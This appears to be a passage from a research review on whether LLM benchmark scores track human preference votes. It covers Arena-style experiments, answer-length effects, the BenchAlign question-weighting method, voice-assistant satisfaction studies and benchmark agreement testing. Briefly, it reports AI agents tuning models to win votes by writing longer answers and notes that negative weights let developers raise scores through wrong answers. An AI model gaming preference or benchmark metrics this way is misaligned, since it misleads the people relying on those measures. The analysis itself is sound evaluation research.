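Eight of the ten models gained on NVIDIA Instruct, and the median change across all ten was a gain of 28 points. Benchmark progress rose by a median of only 2 percentage points. The two changes had a rank correlation of −0.19, so models that improved more on benchmarks did not tend to gain more with voters.

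The eight-of-ten result is weaker evidence of improvement than it sounds, because all ten gaps depend on a single rating for NVIDIA Instruct, whose 95% interval in the first round ran from 990 to 1,200. An error in that rating would shift every gap by the same amount and could easily account for the median gain of 28 points. It couldn't explain the missing correlation, because it wouldn't change how the ten models compare with one another.

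Noise in the other measurements could explain this. The published margins of error suggest that chance would produce about a third of the variance in the ten rating changes. Without the DeepSeek-trained model, which gained by far the most, that share rises to about two thirds. Most of the benchmark changes were too small to mean much. The largest, MiniMax's 18-point fall, was again mostly due to formatting, because 1,435 of its GPQA Diamond answers lacked the required final line, up from 80.

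Suppose the true changes in capability and popularity correlated at 0.8, and that two thirds of the variance in the rating changes and half of the variance in the benchmark changes were real. The expected correlation between the measured changes would then be 0.8 × √(0.67 × 0.5), or about 0.46. The 95% interval around −0.19 runs from about −0.73 to 0.50, so a link this strong is barely compatible with the data, and a weaker one would be harder to rule out.

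After the second round, the correlation between progress and style-controlled ratings across the ten models fell from 0.72 to 0.30. The narrower spread of ratings probably contributed, since the agents' models now spanned 132 points instead of 208. With ten models, chance could also explain a drop of this size.

### Answer length explains more than benchmark progress

In the first round, the longer answer won 72% of the votes that picked a winner. Its share rose from 57% when the two answers were similar in length to 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long.

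Length also explains much of the second round. The change in a model's median answer length had a rank correlation of about 0.9 with the change in its rating without style control, and about 0.6 with style control. Benchmark progress showed no such relation. One agent had concluded from its votes that length was "the only lever" and adjusted its model to write more. Another chose between versions of its model using a reward model that, by the agent's own measurement, agreed with the votes about as well as answer length did.

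The DeepSeek-trained model changed most. In the first round, its median answer was 61 tokens (a few sentences), and more than a fifth of its answers were shorter than 150 characters. Its agent trained it on the winning answers from its comparisons, each repeated 60 times among other data, and wrote a new system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation. The model's chance of beating NVIDIA Instruct rose from about 10% to 39% without style control, and from 23% to 45% with it.

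More than half of the rating gain therefore remained after the adjustment for length and formatting. The model's answers may really have improved. A 61-token reply to a request for advice often leaves out something the user needs, and the model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, rose from 15% to 27%, although its median progress hardly changed. But under style control, a given proportional difference in length always has the same effect on the odds of winning. If voters penalize extremely short answers more than that, some of the remaining 172 points still come from length.

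Length can't be the whole explanation, because the Step-trained model gained 98 points while its answers stayed the same length, and the Kimi-trained model lost points despite writing longer answers. The Astra-trained model is the hardest to reconcile with the single-capability view. It improved most on benchmarks while its typical answer shrank from 519 tokens to 305. Its style-controlled rating stayed level with NVIDIA Instruct's, but without style control it fell from 21 points behind to 93 points behind.

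### How the three explanations fare

The first-round results fit a common cause. They also rule out the simplest sceptical view, that scores and votes agree only because researchers compare old, small models with new, large ones, since these ten models were the same size and appeared in the same week. But sharing a base doesn't remove every common cause. Some agents were better at post-training than others, and a good one would fix its model's mistakes, formatting and unfinished answers together. The Astra-trained model came first among the ten on both measures, and without it the correlation between progress and unadjusted ratings falls from 0.73 to 0.63.

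The second round supports the view that some things affect preference votes without affecting benchmark scores. Votes changed a good deal while benchmark scores hardly changed, and the changes in votes were associated with answer length. This is weaker evidence than an experiment that changed only length, since the agents changed many things at once. The researchers also note that the agents had extra time and computing power, so the gains may not have come from training on the votes. MiniMax M3.1 Flash didn't train on its votes, and its model still gained 68 points.

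The Muse-trained model was excellent at competition mathematics but unpopular in conversation, which would make sense if these are separate skills that usually improve together. If so, ratings should at least follow benchmarks that test conversation, such as WildBench. WildBench scores still correlated with style-controlled ratings at 0.79 in the second round, but changes in those scores had a rank correlation of only about 0.26 with changes in ratings, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with ten models.

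### Other models built on one base

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer series of versions. Meta started with Llama 3.1 70B and repeatedly trained it to be more engaging in chatbots that play characters. Between the third and seventh versions, its win rate against GPT-4o in human comparisons rose from 37.4% to 46.2%, a gain of about 60 rating points. Most benchmark scores stayed roughly level over the versions before launch, although instruction following improved and one programming score fell.

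The seventh version scored below Meta's standard Llama 3 70B on all eight tabulated benchmarks, including 50.5% against 68.0% on competition mathematics. GPT-4o scored 76.6% on the same test but won only slightly more than half of the comparisons. Mathematics is of little use in a chat with a fictional character, so this doesn't establish that voters ignore capability. According to an LLM judge, the share of replies that broke the character's instructions fell from 22.6% to 7.5%, an improvement people could notice. The developers had also mixed Llama's original training data into each version to protect its benchmark scores, so the stability of those scores was partly deliberate.

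A second Meta experiment comes closer to changing style alone. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three copies of a Llama 3 70B model that differed only in how strongly the training rewarded answers likely to receive a heart emoji. In a live test with at least a million requests per copy, the strongest setting raised the rate of heart reactions by 28%. The most visible change was a more positive, "bubbly" tone, and some heavily trained versions learned to sign off with "Bye! Sending Love!"

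Scores from a reward model trained on expert annotators' judgements of helpfulness fell as heart reactions rose. The experiment included no accuracy benchmarks, so it can't show whether the copies became less capable. Users left a heart on only about one message in a thousand, often at the end of a friendly conversation, and they weren't choosing between two answers when they did. Still, the result shows that two measures of what people like can move in opposite directions on the same base model.

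Benchmark scores can also move separately. Gudibande and colleagues found that training models to imitate ChatGPT in general did not improve their accuracy on Natural Questions, but training a model on about 6,000 synthetic questions of the same type raised its accuracy sharply.

Researchers can also keep a model's weights fixed and vary only how long it reasons before answering. Huang and colleagues ran NVIDIA Instruct with reasoning on and off, and reasoning raised the model's score from 64% to 82% on MMLU-Pro and from 66% to 75% on GPQA Diamond. They collected votes only with reasoning off, but other researchers have asked people to compare models with and without it.

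Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) covers three Claude models that users could encounter with or without reasoning. After adjustment for style and loading time, the reasoning versions were rated 26 to 42 points lower. The adjustment for loading time counts against slow models, and without any adjustment two of the three pairs had equal ranks. The reasoning versions won more often on difficult requests, but most requests were easier. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), a smaller comparison of writing, found that giving GPT-5 about 1.5 times as much reasoning changed readers' preferences by 2.9 percentage points, too little for the study to distinguish from no effect.

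Arena's data show a similar pattern for difficult requests, with exceptions. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared models' ratings on hard prompts from expert users with their ratings on general prompts. The typical reasoning model rated 15 points higher on the expert prompts, while the typical model without reasoning rated 9 points lower. But Claude Opus 4.5 gained 85 points without extended reasoning and only 52 with it. Extra reasoning can raise exam scores a lot, but it seems to win votes mainly on requests hard enough to need it, and even then it doesn't do so reliably.

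## Benchmarks reweighted to match preferences

In RSI Arena, some benchmarks ranked the models almost exactly as voters did, while others had no clear relation to the votes. Individual questions probably differ in the same way, so researchers can try to bring a benchmark closer to people's preferences by giving some of its existing questions more weight than others. Gutierrez and colleagues tried this on thousands of models with their method, BenchAlign.

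### Learning one weight per question

BenchAlign starts from a table of right and wrong answers. Each model has a row of ones and zeros, with one entry x for each question. An ordinary benchmark score is the average of that row. BenchAlign instead gives every question a weight w and adds up the weights of the questions that the model answered correctly:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_M x_M

To find the weights, the researchers need a target ranking of some of the models by preference. For every pair in which the target puts model i above model j, they calculate a loss:

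loss = ln(1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

The loss is small when model i's score is well above model j's, and large when the scores are in the wrong order. If the scores were ratings on the natural scale, the loss would be minus the logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability that i beats j. The software adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the total loss over all pairs. The researchers can then score a new model from its answers, without knowing how well people like it.

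Here is an invented example with three models and three questions, in which people prefer A to B and B to C.

| Model | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Plain accuracy | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | wrong | right | 67% | 1 |
| B | right | right | right | 100% | 0 |
| C | wrong | right | right | 67% | −1 |

Suppose all three weights start at 0, so every score is 0 and each of the three pairs has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. In a first step of size 1, a question's weight rises by 0.5 for each pair in which only the preferred model answered it correctly, and falls by 0.5 for each pair in which only the other model did. Question 1 favors the preferred model in two pairs (A over C and B over C), so its weight becomes 1. Question 2 favors the other model in two pairs (B over A and C over A), so its weight becomes −1. All three models answered question 3 correctly,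 so its weight stays at 0. The weighted scores now put the models in the preferred order, and the total loss has fallen from 2.08 to 0.75.

Suppose a fourth model answers only question 1 correctly. Its accuracy is 33%, the lowest of the four, but its weighted score is 1, which ties it with A for first place.

The negative weight means a model loses a point for answering question 2 correctly. Gutierrez and colleagues allow this deliberately, because some right answers are typical of models that rank low on the target. They report that forbidding negative weights made the agreement worse. But with negative weights, a developer could raise a model's score by teaching it to get certain questions wrong.

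### Thousands of models, but no new human votes

The answers came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which Kearns and Hardy and colleagues also analysed. Gutierrez and colleagues dropped models with missing results, leaving 4,364 models and 21,065 questions from five benchmarks: BIG-Bench Hard, MMLU-Pro, GPQA, MATH and MuSR, a set of reasoning problems based on short stories.

Nobody has collected votes on thousands of models, so the researchers used reward models to produce the target rankings. The reward models scored each model's answers to the prompts in IFEval, a sixth benchmark on the leaderboard, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, such as listing 100 random names in capital letters with five in italics. The researchers left IFEval out of the questions available for weighting.

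The main target for helpfulness was ArmoRM, a reward model that scores an answer separately on several qualities. Its helpfulness score is based on human annotations from HelpSteer. A second target was a helpfulness reward model built on GPT-2 Large, a small language model from 2019. People therefore influenced the rankings only through the reward models' training data, and nobody compared the 4,364 models directly.

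The researchers then tested the weights on models they had not used to train them. In three tests, they trained the weights on models below a certain size and used them to rank the larger ones. In a fourth, they held out a random 2% of models of all sizes. The table gives rank correlations with the target. "Best single task" means whichever of the 52 benchmark parts agreed best with the target.

| Models ranked | Reward model | Plain accuracy | Best single task | Weighted score |
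|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 70 billion parameters (142 models) | ArmoRM | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| | GPT-2 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Above 30 billion (255) | ArmoRM | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| | GPT-2 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Above 13 billion (845) | ArmoRM | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| | GPT-2 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Random 2% of all sizes (about 87) | ArmoRM | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| | GPT-2 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.80 |

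Reweighting helped a lot when ArmoRM was the target. Among models above 70 billion parameters, plain accuracy put 54% of pairs in the right order, barely better than guessing, while the weighted score got 78% right. Reweighting also raised the correlation with ArmoRM's honesty scores from 0.37 to 0.73 among models above 30 billion parameters.

Choosing a single suitable task produced a good part of the improvement. For the GPT-2 target above 70 billion parameters, it produced nearly all of the improvement, so a researcher who wanted only a rough match to that target would gain little from using 21,065 weights.

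The results also differed greatly between the two helpfulness targets, although both reward models are supposed to measure the same quality. A benchmark that matches one may match the other poorly, and we can't tell from the experiment which is closer to what people want. In another test, reward models scored solutions to hard precalculus problems. Among models above 13 billion parameters, one reward model's ranking correlated with accuracy at −0.22, so it tended to give higher scores to less accurate models. Reweighting raised the correlation to 0.26. That is a success by BenchAlign's standard, but few people would want a mathematics benchmark to match such a ranking.

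### How much of the agreement is capability

Even plain accuracy agreed somewhat with the targets, so Gutierrez and colleagues suggested a "potential overlap" between capability and perceived preference. The correlation of 0.61 between plain accuracy and ArmoRM across all sizes fits that suggestion, because the leaderboard's models range from under a billion to over 70 billion parameters.

Range restriction can explain part of the drop in correlation among large models. The fall from 0.61 among all models to about 0.33 among those above 30 billion parameters would occur if accuracy varied a little under half as much in the second group. The correlation of 0.15 above 70 billion would require accuracy to vary only a fifth as much as it does among all models, which is harder to believe. Plain accuracy also agreed with the target slightly less well among models above 13 billion parameters than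 among those above 30 billion. Range restriction alone would tend to produce the opposite, because the models above 13 billion span a wider range of sizes, but the difference is within the margins of error.

Differences in plain accuracy can't explain the gain from reweighting. Among models above 30 billion parameters, the weighted score correlates with the target at 0.71 and plain accuracy correlates with it at 0.33. Whatever the correlation between the two scores themselves, the partial correlation between the weighted score and the target, holding plain accuracy constant, is at least

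√((0.71² − 0.33²) / (1 − 0.33²)) = 0.67

However, plain accuracy is an imperfect measure of capability, so controlling for it can leave a correlation that capability actually explains. Suppose capability alone connected the weighted score, plain accuracy and the target. For the weighted score to correlate with the target at 0.71, the target's loading on capability would have to be at least 0.71. Plain accuracy correlates with the target at 0.33, so its own loading could be at most 0.33 / 0.71, which is less than 0.5. Even at the unfavourable ends of both margins of error, it could be only about 0.7.

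An average over 21,065 questions should measure general capability much better than that. It might not if many large models had trained on leaked questions or lost marks for misformatted answers, and both problems are common. If neither problem is the cause, the pattern of a model's right and wrong answers must contain information about the target that its overall accuracy doesn't.

### What else the weights could be detecting

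This extra information may be about the qualities people like, but the target ranking also depends on whether a model has learned to behave like an assistant at all. The leaderboard includes both chat-tuned models and base models, which only continue text. A base model asked for 100 names in capitals may produce more instructions instead, and any reasonable reward model will give that a low score.

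Chat tuning also affects benchmark answers. Burnell and colleagues found that it was associated with better scores on reasoning tasks and worse scores on predicting text. If chat tuning made question 1 in the invented example easier and question 2 harder, the weighted score would only separate chat-tuned models from the rest. It would then agree with almost any measure of preference, because people and reward models both prefer responses that answer a prompt over ones that continue its text.

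A narrower possibility is that the weights reflect skill at following instructions. All the target prompts contain explicit instructions, so a reward model could score models higher just for obeying them. People value this skill too. In the study of four Llama models by Schaeffer and colleagues, the benchmark with the second-highest average correlation with human scores tested whether a model would follow an instruction that went against its usual tendency. But if BenchAlign's weights reflect instruction following, researchers could measure that more directly with IFEval itself.

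Gutierrez and colleagues also used ArmoRM's verbosity score as a target, and the results suggest that the weights can depend on the type of model. On the random 2% of models, the weighted score correlated with verbosity at 0.64, compared with 0.22 for plain accuracy. Right and wrong answers contain no direct information about reply length, so the weights probably reflected which kinds of model tend to be wordy. Above 70 billion parameters, the correlation was −0.04, so the pattern among smaller models no longer held. The helpfulness weights did carry over to large models, which makes them more useful but doesn't show what they measure.

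Related models could also inflate the results. The leaderboard has so many variants of the same base models that a random 2% will include close relatives of models in the training set. A model's rank could then be predicted just by matching its pattern of answers to a relative's, and the correlation of 0.90 may partly reflect this. Holding out large models removes variants of the same size from the training set, but leaves smaller models that the same developer trained on similar data.

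Gutierrez and colleagues tested whether benchmark weights work better on models from the family they were trained on. They trained separate sets of weights on 64 models from each of five families, then used each set to rank larger Llama or Qwen models. The best weights came from the same family as the ranked models in 11 of 24 comparisons, or 46%. A random choice among five families would be right 20% of the time, yet they concluded that choosing the same family was not very different from choosing at random. Because the 24 comparisons overlap a good deal, the result is modest evidence that weights work better within a family.

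Weights learned from older models remained useful for at least one more generation. When trained on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2 models, they ranked later Llama and Qwen versions with a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for plain accuracy. The weights may have captured a characteristic of those two families, since the test included no others.

### Predicting physics scores from a rap

The researchers also looked at which questions received the most weight. For this they replaced the preference target with a ranking of models by their scores on the physics part of MMLU-Pro. They gave BenchAlign only six tasks to work with, five of which had little relation to physics scores:

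| Task | Questions |
|---|---|
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 541 |
| Working out where a character would look for an object | 256 |
| Judging statements about sports | 250 |
| Keeping track of three shuffled objects | 250 |
| Assigning people to teams | 250 |
| Hard geometry problems | 132 |

Geometry was the only task directly connected to physics, and the connection was mild. Yet four of the researchers' five examples of questions with almost no weight were geometry problems. The most heavily weighted questions included a story about a teacher's missing gradebook and a request to write a rap without the words "Yo", "check" and "peace". Instruction-following questions were by far the largest group in the top tenth by weight, but they made up 32% of all the questions, so many would be expected there anyway.

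Reweighting nevertheless raised the correlation between physics scores and the combined sports and shuffled-object tasks from about 0.15 to 0.48. A question that asks for a rap without the word "Yo" has nothing to do with physics, so questions like it must help predict physics scores because of which models answer them correctly.

General capability could be part of the reason. But if every question measured general capability with some noise, an ordinary average of 500 questions should have agreed with the physics ranking fairly well. Instead, the agreement depended on giving particular questions more, less or negative weight. That would make sense if the answers reflect which type of model gave them. Suppose models from one developer had unusually good science data in their training and also happened to get the gradebook story right. Correct answers about the story would then predict physics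 scores until models from another developer, with different habits, joined the comparison.

Gutierrez and colleagues interpret the weights more favourably, as reflecting hidden capabilities shared by several tasks. The experiment can't separate the two interpretations, because a hidden capability and a family resemblance would both make unrelated questions informative. When the available tasks were science and mathematics subjects that already agreed closely with the physics ranking, reweighting slightly reduced the agreement. The method seems to help most when the questions are poor measures of the target, which is also when the weights are hardest to justify by the questions' content.

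There is little reason to interpret individual weights. The largest ones in the physics experiment were practically equal, at 0.0117 or 0.0118. The main experiments had several times as many questions as models, so many different sets of weights could have reproduced the training ranking. Schaeffer and colleagues had the same problem on a smaller scale and declined to draw strong conclusions from their weights. Gutierrez and colleagues did find that 86% to 91% of the most heavily weighted questions stayed the same when they repeated the training with different random seeds. The choice of questions is therefore unlikely to be an accident of the seed, but questions that only indicate a model's type would be just as stable as long as the models were largely the same.

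Their claim that 10 or 20 well-chosen models can replace thousands also calls for caution. The researchers tried many groups of models of similar size and picked the best by how well the resulting weights ranked the test models. A user couldn't do this in advance, and the best of many groups can do well by luck. With the GPT-2 target and test models above 30 billion parameters, the best group was ten models averaging less than 0.4 billion parameters. But when the researchers trained on the smallest models without this selection, using ArmoRM as the target, the weights ranked large models no better than chance. Without choosing among groups, BenchAlign needed about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions.

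### The missing control

BenchAlign's results show that weighted answers to exam questions can predict a reward model's ranking better than overall accuracy does. To show that the weights capture preference, researchers would need to test whether the weighted answers still predict preference after controlling for general capability and chat tuning.

Much of the necessary data already exists. Researchers could restrict the comparison to chat-tuned models, estimate capability from questions not used in the weighting, and calculate the partial correlation between the weighted score and the target, controlling for that estimate. They should hold out whole model families instead of individual models, so that the weights aren't tested on relatives of the models used to fit them. The 255 models above 30 billion parameters would be enough to detect a partial correlation of 0.2 if the models were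 independent.

In a second test, researchers would train benchmark weights only to separate chat-tuned models from base models, then measure how well the resulting scores agree with ArmoRM's helpfulness ranking. If the correlation came close to 0.71 among large models, BenchAlign would have learned little besides chat tuning. A much lower correlation would make it more plausible that BenchAlign had also learned qualities that lead people to prefer one assistant over another.

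The honesty results need a further comparison, of the kind Campbell and Fiske proposed, to check that weights trained on the honesty ranking predict honesty better than they predict helpfulness.

### Predicting satisfaction with voice assistants

*Putting HUMANS first* (Gan, Held and Yang, 2026) applied a similar idea to real people's ratings of audio models, which hold spoken conversations. The researchers recruited 776 people in the United States, each of whom talked to one of seven assistants for ten minutes. Some chatted freely, while others had a task such as booking a flight in a simulated system. Afterwards, all participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 6.

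The researchers also tested the assistants on 15,964 benchmark items, covering skills such as recognising speech, answering trivia questions and refusing harmful requests. The average benchmark score correlated with average satisfaction at 0.85. With seven models, a conventional 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.27 to 0.98. Without Ultravox, which came last on both measures, the published averages give a correlation of 0.72.

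Gan and colleagues then used ridge regression to predict each model's satisfaction rating y from its scores on individual items. Ridge regression chooses the weights and a constant b that minimise

Σ(y − b − w·x)² + α Σw²

The first sum, over models, measures the prediction errors. The second, over items, is a penalty that keeps the weights small, and α sets its strength. Without the penalty, infinitely many combinations of weights on a hundred items would predict six or seven ratings perfectly.

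The regression's best result, a correlation of 0.978 using 100 items, is much less impressive than it looks. For each test, the researchers trained the regression on six models and predicted the ratings of all seven, so six of the seven predictions were for models whose ratings it had already used. They acknowledge that this inflates the correlation, and they also ran a fairer test. They trained on five models, predicted which of the other two models people preferred, and repeated this for all 21 possible pairs.

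| Items used | Pairs in the right order, regression | Pairs in the right order, plain score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 carefully selected items | 88% | 83% |
| 100 random items | 76% | 83% |
| All 15,964 items | 86% | 81% |

With all the items, the regression ordered 18 pairs correctly and the plain score ordered 17. With the selected items, the regression's advantage was also about one pair. These percentages are averages over 100 repetitions with different selections of items but the same seven models. With random items, the regression did worse than the plain score, probably because the weights fitted chance patterns in five models' answers.

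Human ratings are a better target than a reward model's scores, but seven models are far too few to hold capability constant or to separate one kind of satisfaction from another. People rated speech understanding, naturalness, response quality and effectiveness as well as overall satisfaction, and the researchers released a separate regression for each. Across the seven models, however, the average ratings for any two of these qualities correlated at 0.95 or more, so weights trained to predict naturalness would predict effectiveness almost equally well.

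Of the 621 people who mentioned a problem in their comments, 43% complained of a robotic or unnatural way of speaking and 9% of poor speech recognition. Two versions of GPT-4o-mini show how much the voice can matter. One produced speech directly, and the other wrote text for a separate program to read aloud. Their benchmark scores were close, at 0.47 and 0.50, but people's average satisfaction was 3.7 with the first and 4.5 with the second. That gap is half as large as the one between the best and worst of the seven assistants. The first version often changed its voice or glitched mid-conversation.

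## What agreement with human rankings shows about a benchmark

BenchAlign learns its weights from a target ranking, but developers more often build a benchmark first and then recommend it because it ranks models much as Chatbot Arena does. Four well-known benchmarks from 2024 had reported correlations with Arena of 0.93 or more. Lower cost is a large part of the appeal. *MixEval* (Ni, Xue and colleagues, 2024) estimated that enough paid votes to rate a single model would cost about $2,900.

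### Four benchmarks that agree with Arena

AlpacaEval uses an LLM judge to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed opponent. The judge tends to favour the longer answer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) fitted a formula to the judge's choices, with terms for the model, the instruction and the difference in length, and used it to calculate how often each model would have won if the two answers had been equally long. This adjustment raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

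Arena's own researchers built Arena-Hard, described in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024). They used a language model to grade Arena requests for qualities such as specificity and complexity, and kept 500 demanding ones. An LLM judge compares each of a model's answers with one from an older version of GPT-4.

*WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses 1,024 tasks chosen from more than a million logged conversations between people and chatbots. The judge works through a checklist written for each task. In one version, it compares the answer with those of three other models and counts a narrow win by a much longer answer as a tie. In the other, it scores each answer separately.

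In MixEval, a language model extracts each answer and checks it against a key, but doesn't judge its quality. Ni and colleagues collected about 2 million questions that people had written on the web and matched them with the most similar questions in existing benchmarks, which come with answer keys. Nearly a third of the resulting 4,000 questions are from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and about a fifth are from MMLU. MixEval-Hard is a subset of 1,000 questions that accurate models tend to get wrong.

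| Benchmark | How it marks answers | Correlation with Arena, according to its developers |
|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled AlpacaEval | LLM judge, adjusted for length | 0.98 |
| Arena-Hard | LLM judge | 0.99 |
| WildBench, comparisons | LLM judge with a checklist | 0.98 |
| WildBench, separate scores | LLM judge with a checklist | 0.95 |
| MixEval | Answer key | 0.93 |
| MixEval-Hard | Answer key | 0.96 |

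Ranking the benchmarks by this column would be a mistake, because each team used different models, Arena ratings from a different date and sometimes a different kind of correlation. When Lin and colleagues calculated correlations with Arena, they got 0.89 for length-controlled AlpacaEval and 0.91 for Arena-Hard. Each team's own benchmark also did well in its comparison. Ni and colleagues' two benchmarks, for example, were about 10 percentage points ahead of the best existing one.

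The rankings that these teams published in 2024 are out of date, but researchers still use some of the benchmarks. RSI Arena ran Arena-Hard and WildBench on its ten models in autumn 2026. MixEval is less useful now because GPT-4 Turbo already scored 89% on it in 2024, which leaves little room to separate current models. The best score on MixEval-Hard that year was only 65%, so the harder version left more room.

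MixEval is the most informative of the four about whether benchmark scores and human ratings have a common cause. An LLM judge might favor the same styles as voters, but MixEval uses an answer key, which can't introduce that bias. Its 0.93 correlation with human rankings must therefore come from competence or from something that accompanies it.

### Benchmarks close to Arena are close to one another

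Ni and colleagues also correlated some two dozen benchmarks with Arena and with one another. The benchmarks that agreed with Arena also tended to agree with one another, and the rest agreed with few other benchmarks. The researchers suggest that the first group reflects a "true" ranking of models, though a shared factor would produce the same pattern.

Part of the pattern is unavoidable, however. If two benchmarks each correlate at 0.9 with Arena across the same models, their correlation with each other can't be lower than

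0.9 × 0.9 − √((1 − 0.9²)(1 − 0.9²)) = 0.62

Two benchmarks that each correlate at 0.5 with Arena could correlate with each other anywhere from −0.5 to 1. Stronger correlations with Arena raise the bottom of that range, so it isn't surprising that the benchmarks that correlate most strongly with Arena also correlate strongly with each other, whatever Arena measures.

The benchmarks further from Arena tell us more:

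| Benchmark | What models have to do | Correlation with Arena | Correlation with a similar benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Solve school mathematics problems | 0.78 | 0.66 (MATH) |
| ARC-Easy | Answer easier school science questions | 0.58 | 0.84 (ARC-Challenge) |
| MATH | Solve competition mathematics | 0.50 | 0.66 (GSM8K) |
| BoolQ | Answer yes-or-no questions about a passage | 0.37 | – |
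| MBPP | Write short programs | 0.28 | 0.83 (HumanEval) |

MATH's correlations are consistent with one shared factor. Multiplying its correlation with GSM8K by GSM8K's correlation with Arena gives 0.66 × 0.78 = 0.51, almost exactly MATH's own correlation with Arena. Holding GSM8K constant therefore leaves a partial correlation between MATH and Arena of about −0.03. One factor doesn't explain MBPP's correlations, because a benchmark so weakly correlated with Arena should also correlate weakly with other benchmarks, and MBPP correlated at 0.83 with another programming test. Programming skill apparently varied between these models in a way that mattered little to voters, or at least to their overall ratings.

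These numbers come from public leaderboards in early 2024, and each pair of benchmarks had a different set of models in common, sometimes fewer than 15. They may also be out of date, because programming tests had some of the highest loadings on the common factor among the 156 more recent models in the neuropsychological study described earlier. If developers have since made programming a priority for nearly every model, as the view that separate skills improve together would suggest, then MBPP's weak agreement with Arena was specific to the models of 2024.

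Ni and colleagues attribute much of the agreement to breadth. Ten of 13 general benchmarks had correlations above 0.5 with Arena, compared with one of eight specialised ones. Breadth could help because it covers the topics people ask about, or because an average over many topics measures general capability better. Another comparison gives some support to the first explanation. Agreement with Arena was clearly lower when the researchers drew questions from the same benchmarks in the same proportions but didn't match them to web questions. The choice of questions therefore matters as well as the choice of benchmarks, though the matched questions might just be better at separating strong models from weak ones.

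Another result suggests that the agreement reflects capability. Ni and colleagues tested base models alongside the chat models made from them, and the two sets of MixEval scores correlated at 0.95. They infer that people's preferences depend more on what a model learns in pretraining than on its later training as an assistant. The data don't establish this, since nobody voted on the base models, but they do show that MixEval scores hardly reflect post-training. If voters care about the tone and manner a model acquires in post-training, MixEval scores will hardly reflect that, yet they still correlated with voters' ratings at 0.93.

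### How the choice of models changes the agreement

Researchers call this validation method benchmark agreement testing. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) examined it using more than 40 benchmarks and found that the results depend heavily on choices that developers rarely explain. Correlations are unstable when the set of models is small, and they are lower when the models are close in ability than when they are drawn from the whole range. A new benchmark can also agree well with one established benchmark and poorly with another, so a developer can choose the one that gives the higher correlation.

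The BenchBench paper recommends using at least ten models drawn at random, reporting results separately for wide and narrow ranges of ability, and comparing the benchmark against an average of several established ones. The BenchBench software carries out these steps, and an accompanying leaderboard ranks benchmarks by how well they agree with the rest. Ten models is a bare minimum, because even a correlation of 0.93 across ten models has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.72 to 0.98.

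The averaged reference makes results easier to reproduce, but it doesn't help with the problem of a common cause. An average of many benchmarks is nearly a capability index, so agreement with it shows that a new test measures capability well but adds no evidence about what people prefer.

MixEval's published scores show how much the range of models matters. They include Arena ratings for 34 models, from MPT-7B-Chat at 927 points to GPT-4o at 1287. Splitting these models into three groups by rating gives the following rank correlations:

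| Models | Arena ratings | MixEval and Arena | MixEval-Hard and Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 | 927 to 1287 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Top 10 | 1178 to 1287 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Middle 12 | 1102 to 1156 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| Bottom 12 | 927 to 1093 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The middle group, which covers only 54 rating points, has by far the weakest agreement on both tests. Its best model would beat its worst in about 58% of votes under the Bradley–Terry formula. The correlation drops much less for MixEval-Hard than for MixEval, so the two tests differ in usefulness far more than their headline correlations of 0.93 and 0.97 suggest. Among the top five models, the correlations fall to −0.10 and 0.60, but five models are too few for either number to mean much.

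Across the full range of models, a much simpler test matches human ratings nearly as well. The MMLU questions within MixEval have a rank correlation of about 0.90 with the ratings of the same 34 models. The comparison slightly favors MMLU because Ni and colleagues selected the questions for their resemblance to what people ask on the web. Still, when the models range from MPT-7B-Chat to GPT-4o, a benchmark with a correlation of 0.93 is only a slight improvement on these questions.

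The capability estimates from Zhu and from Ren and colleagues had correlations of 0.70 and 0.62 with Arena, lower than MixEval's 0.93. The difference can't be attributed to MixEval itself, because the lower figures come from other models and other dates. A fair comparison needs the capability index and the new benchmark to rank the same models.

### Predicting Arena ratings from consistency

*Model Consistency as a Cheap yet Predictive Proxy for LLM Elo Scores* (Ramaswamy, Demeure and Rrapaj, 2025) provides a clearer example, because its proxy ignores everything a model writes to its users. The model being scored judges pairs of answers that other models wrote to Arena users, and the proxy measures how consistently it prefers one of those models to the other.

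Suppose the judge prefers model A to model B in a share p of their contests. The researchers average p × (1 − p) over all the pairs of models and compute

consistency = 1 − 4 × average of p(1 − p)

A judge that splits its choices evenly between the models in each pair has a consistency of 0, and one that always prefers the same model of each pair has a consistency of 1. Consistency is 0.64 if the judge picks the same model 90% of the time and 0.04 if it does so 60% of the time.

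Ramaswamy and colleagues tested 24 judges on 2,800 pairs of answers. The judges' consistency correlated at 0.91 with their own Arena ratings, and a linear fit predicted those ratings with an average error of 35 points. The formula doesn't check whether the judge chose the better answer, so a judge that reliably preferred the worse model would get a perfect score. The measure works because weak models judge erratically and also write poor answers.

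The ratings of these 24 models ranged from 1008 to 1315. When Ramaswamy and colleagues divided the models into three clusters, the correlation was 0.74 in the lowest, 0.76 in the middle and 0.12 in the highest. The clusters are small, and the researchers acknowledge that the measure can't distinguish between the best models. They propose it as a rough, inexpensive estimate for a new model, and it remains useful for that. But few people would conclude from the 0.91 correlation that users value consistent judging in an assistant, and the same caution should apply when the proxy is a set of questions that looks more like conversation.

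### What a developer should report

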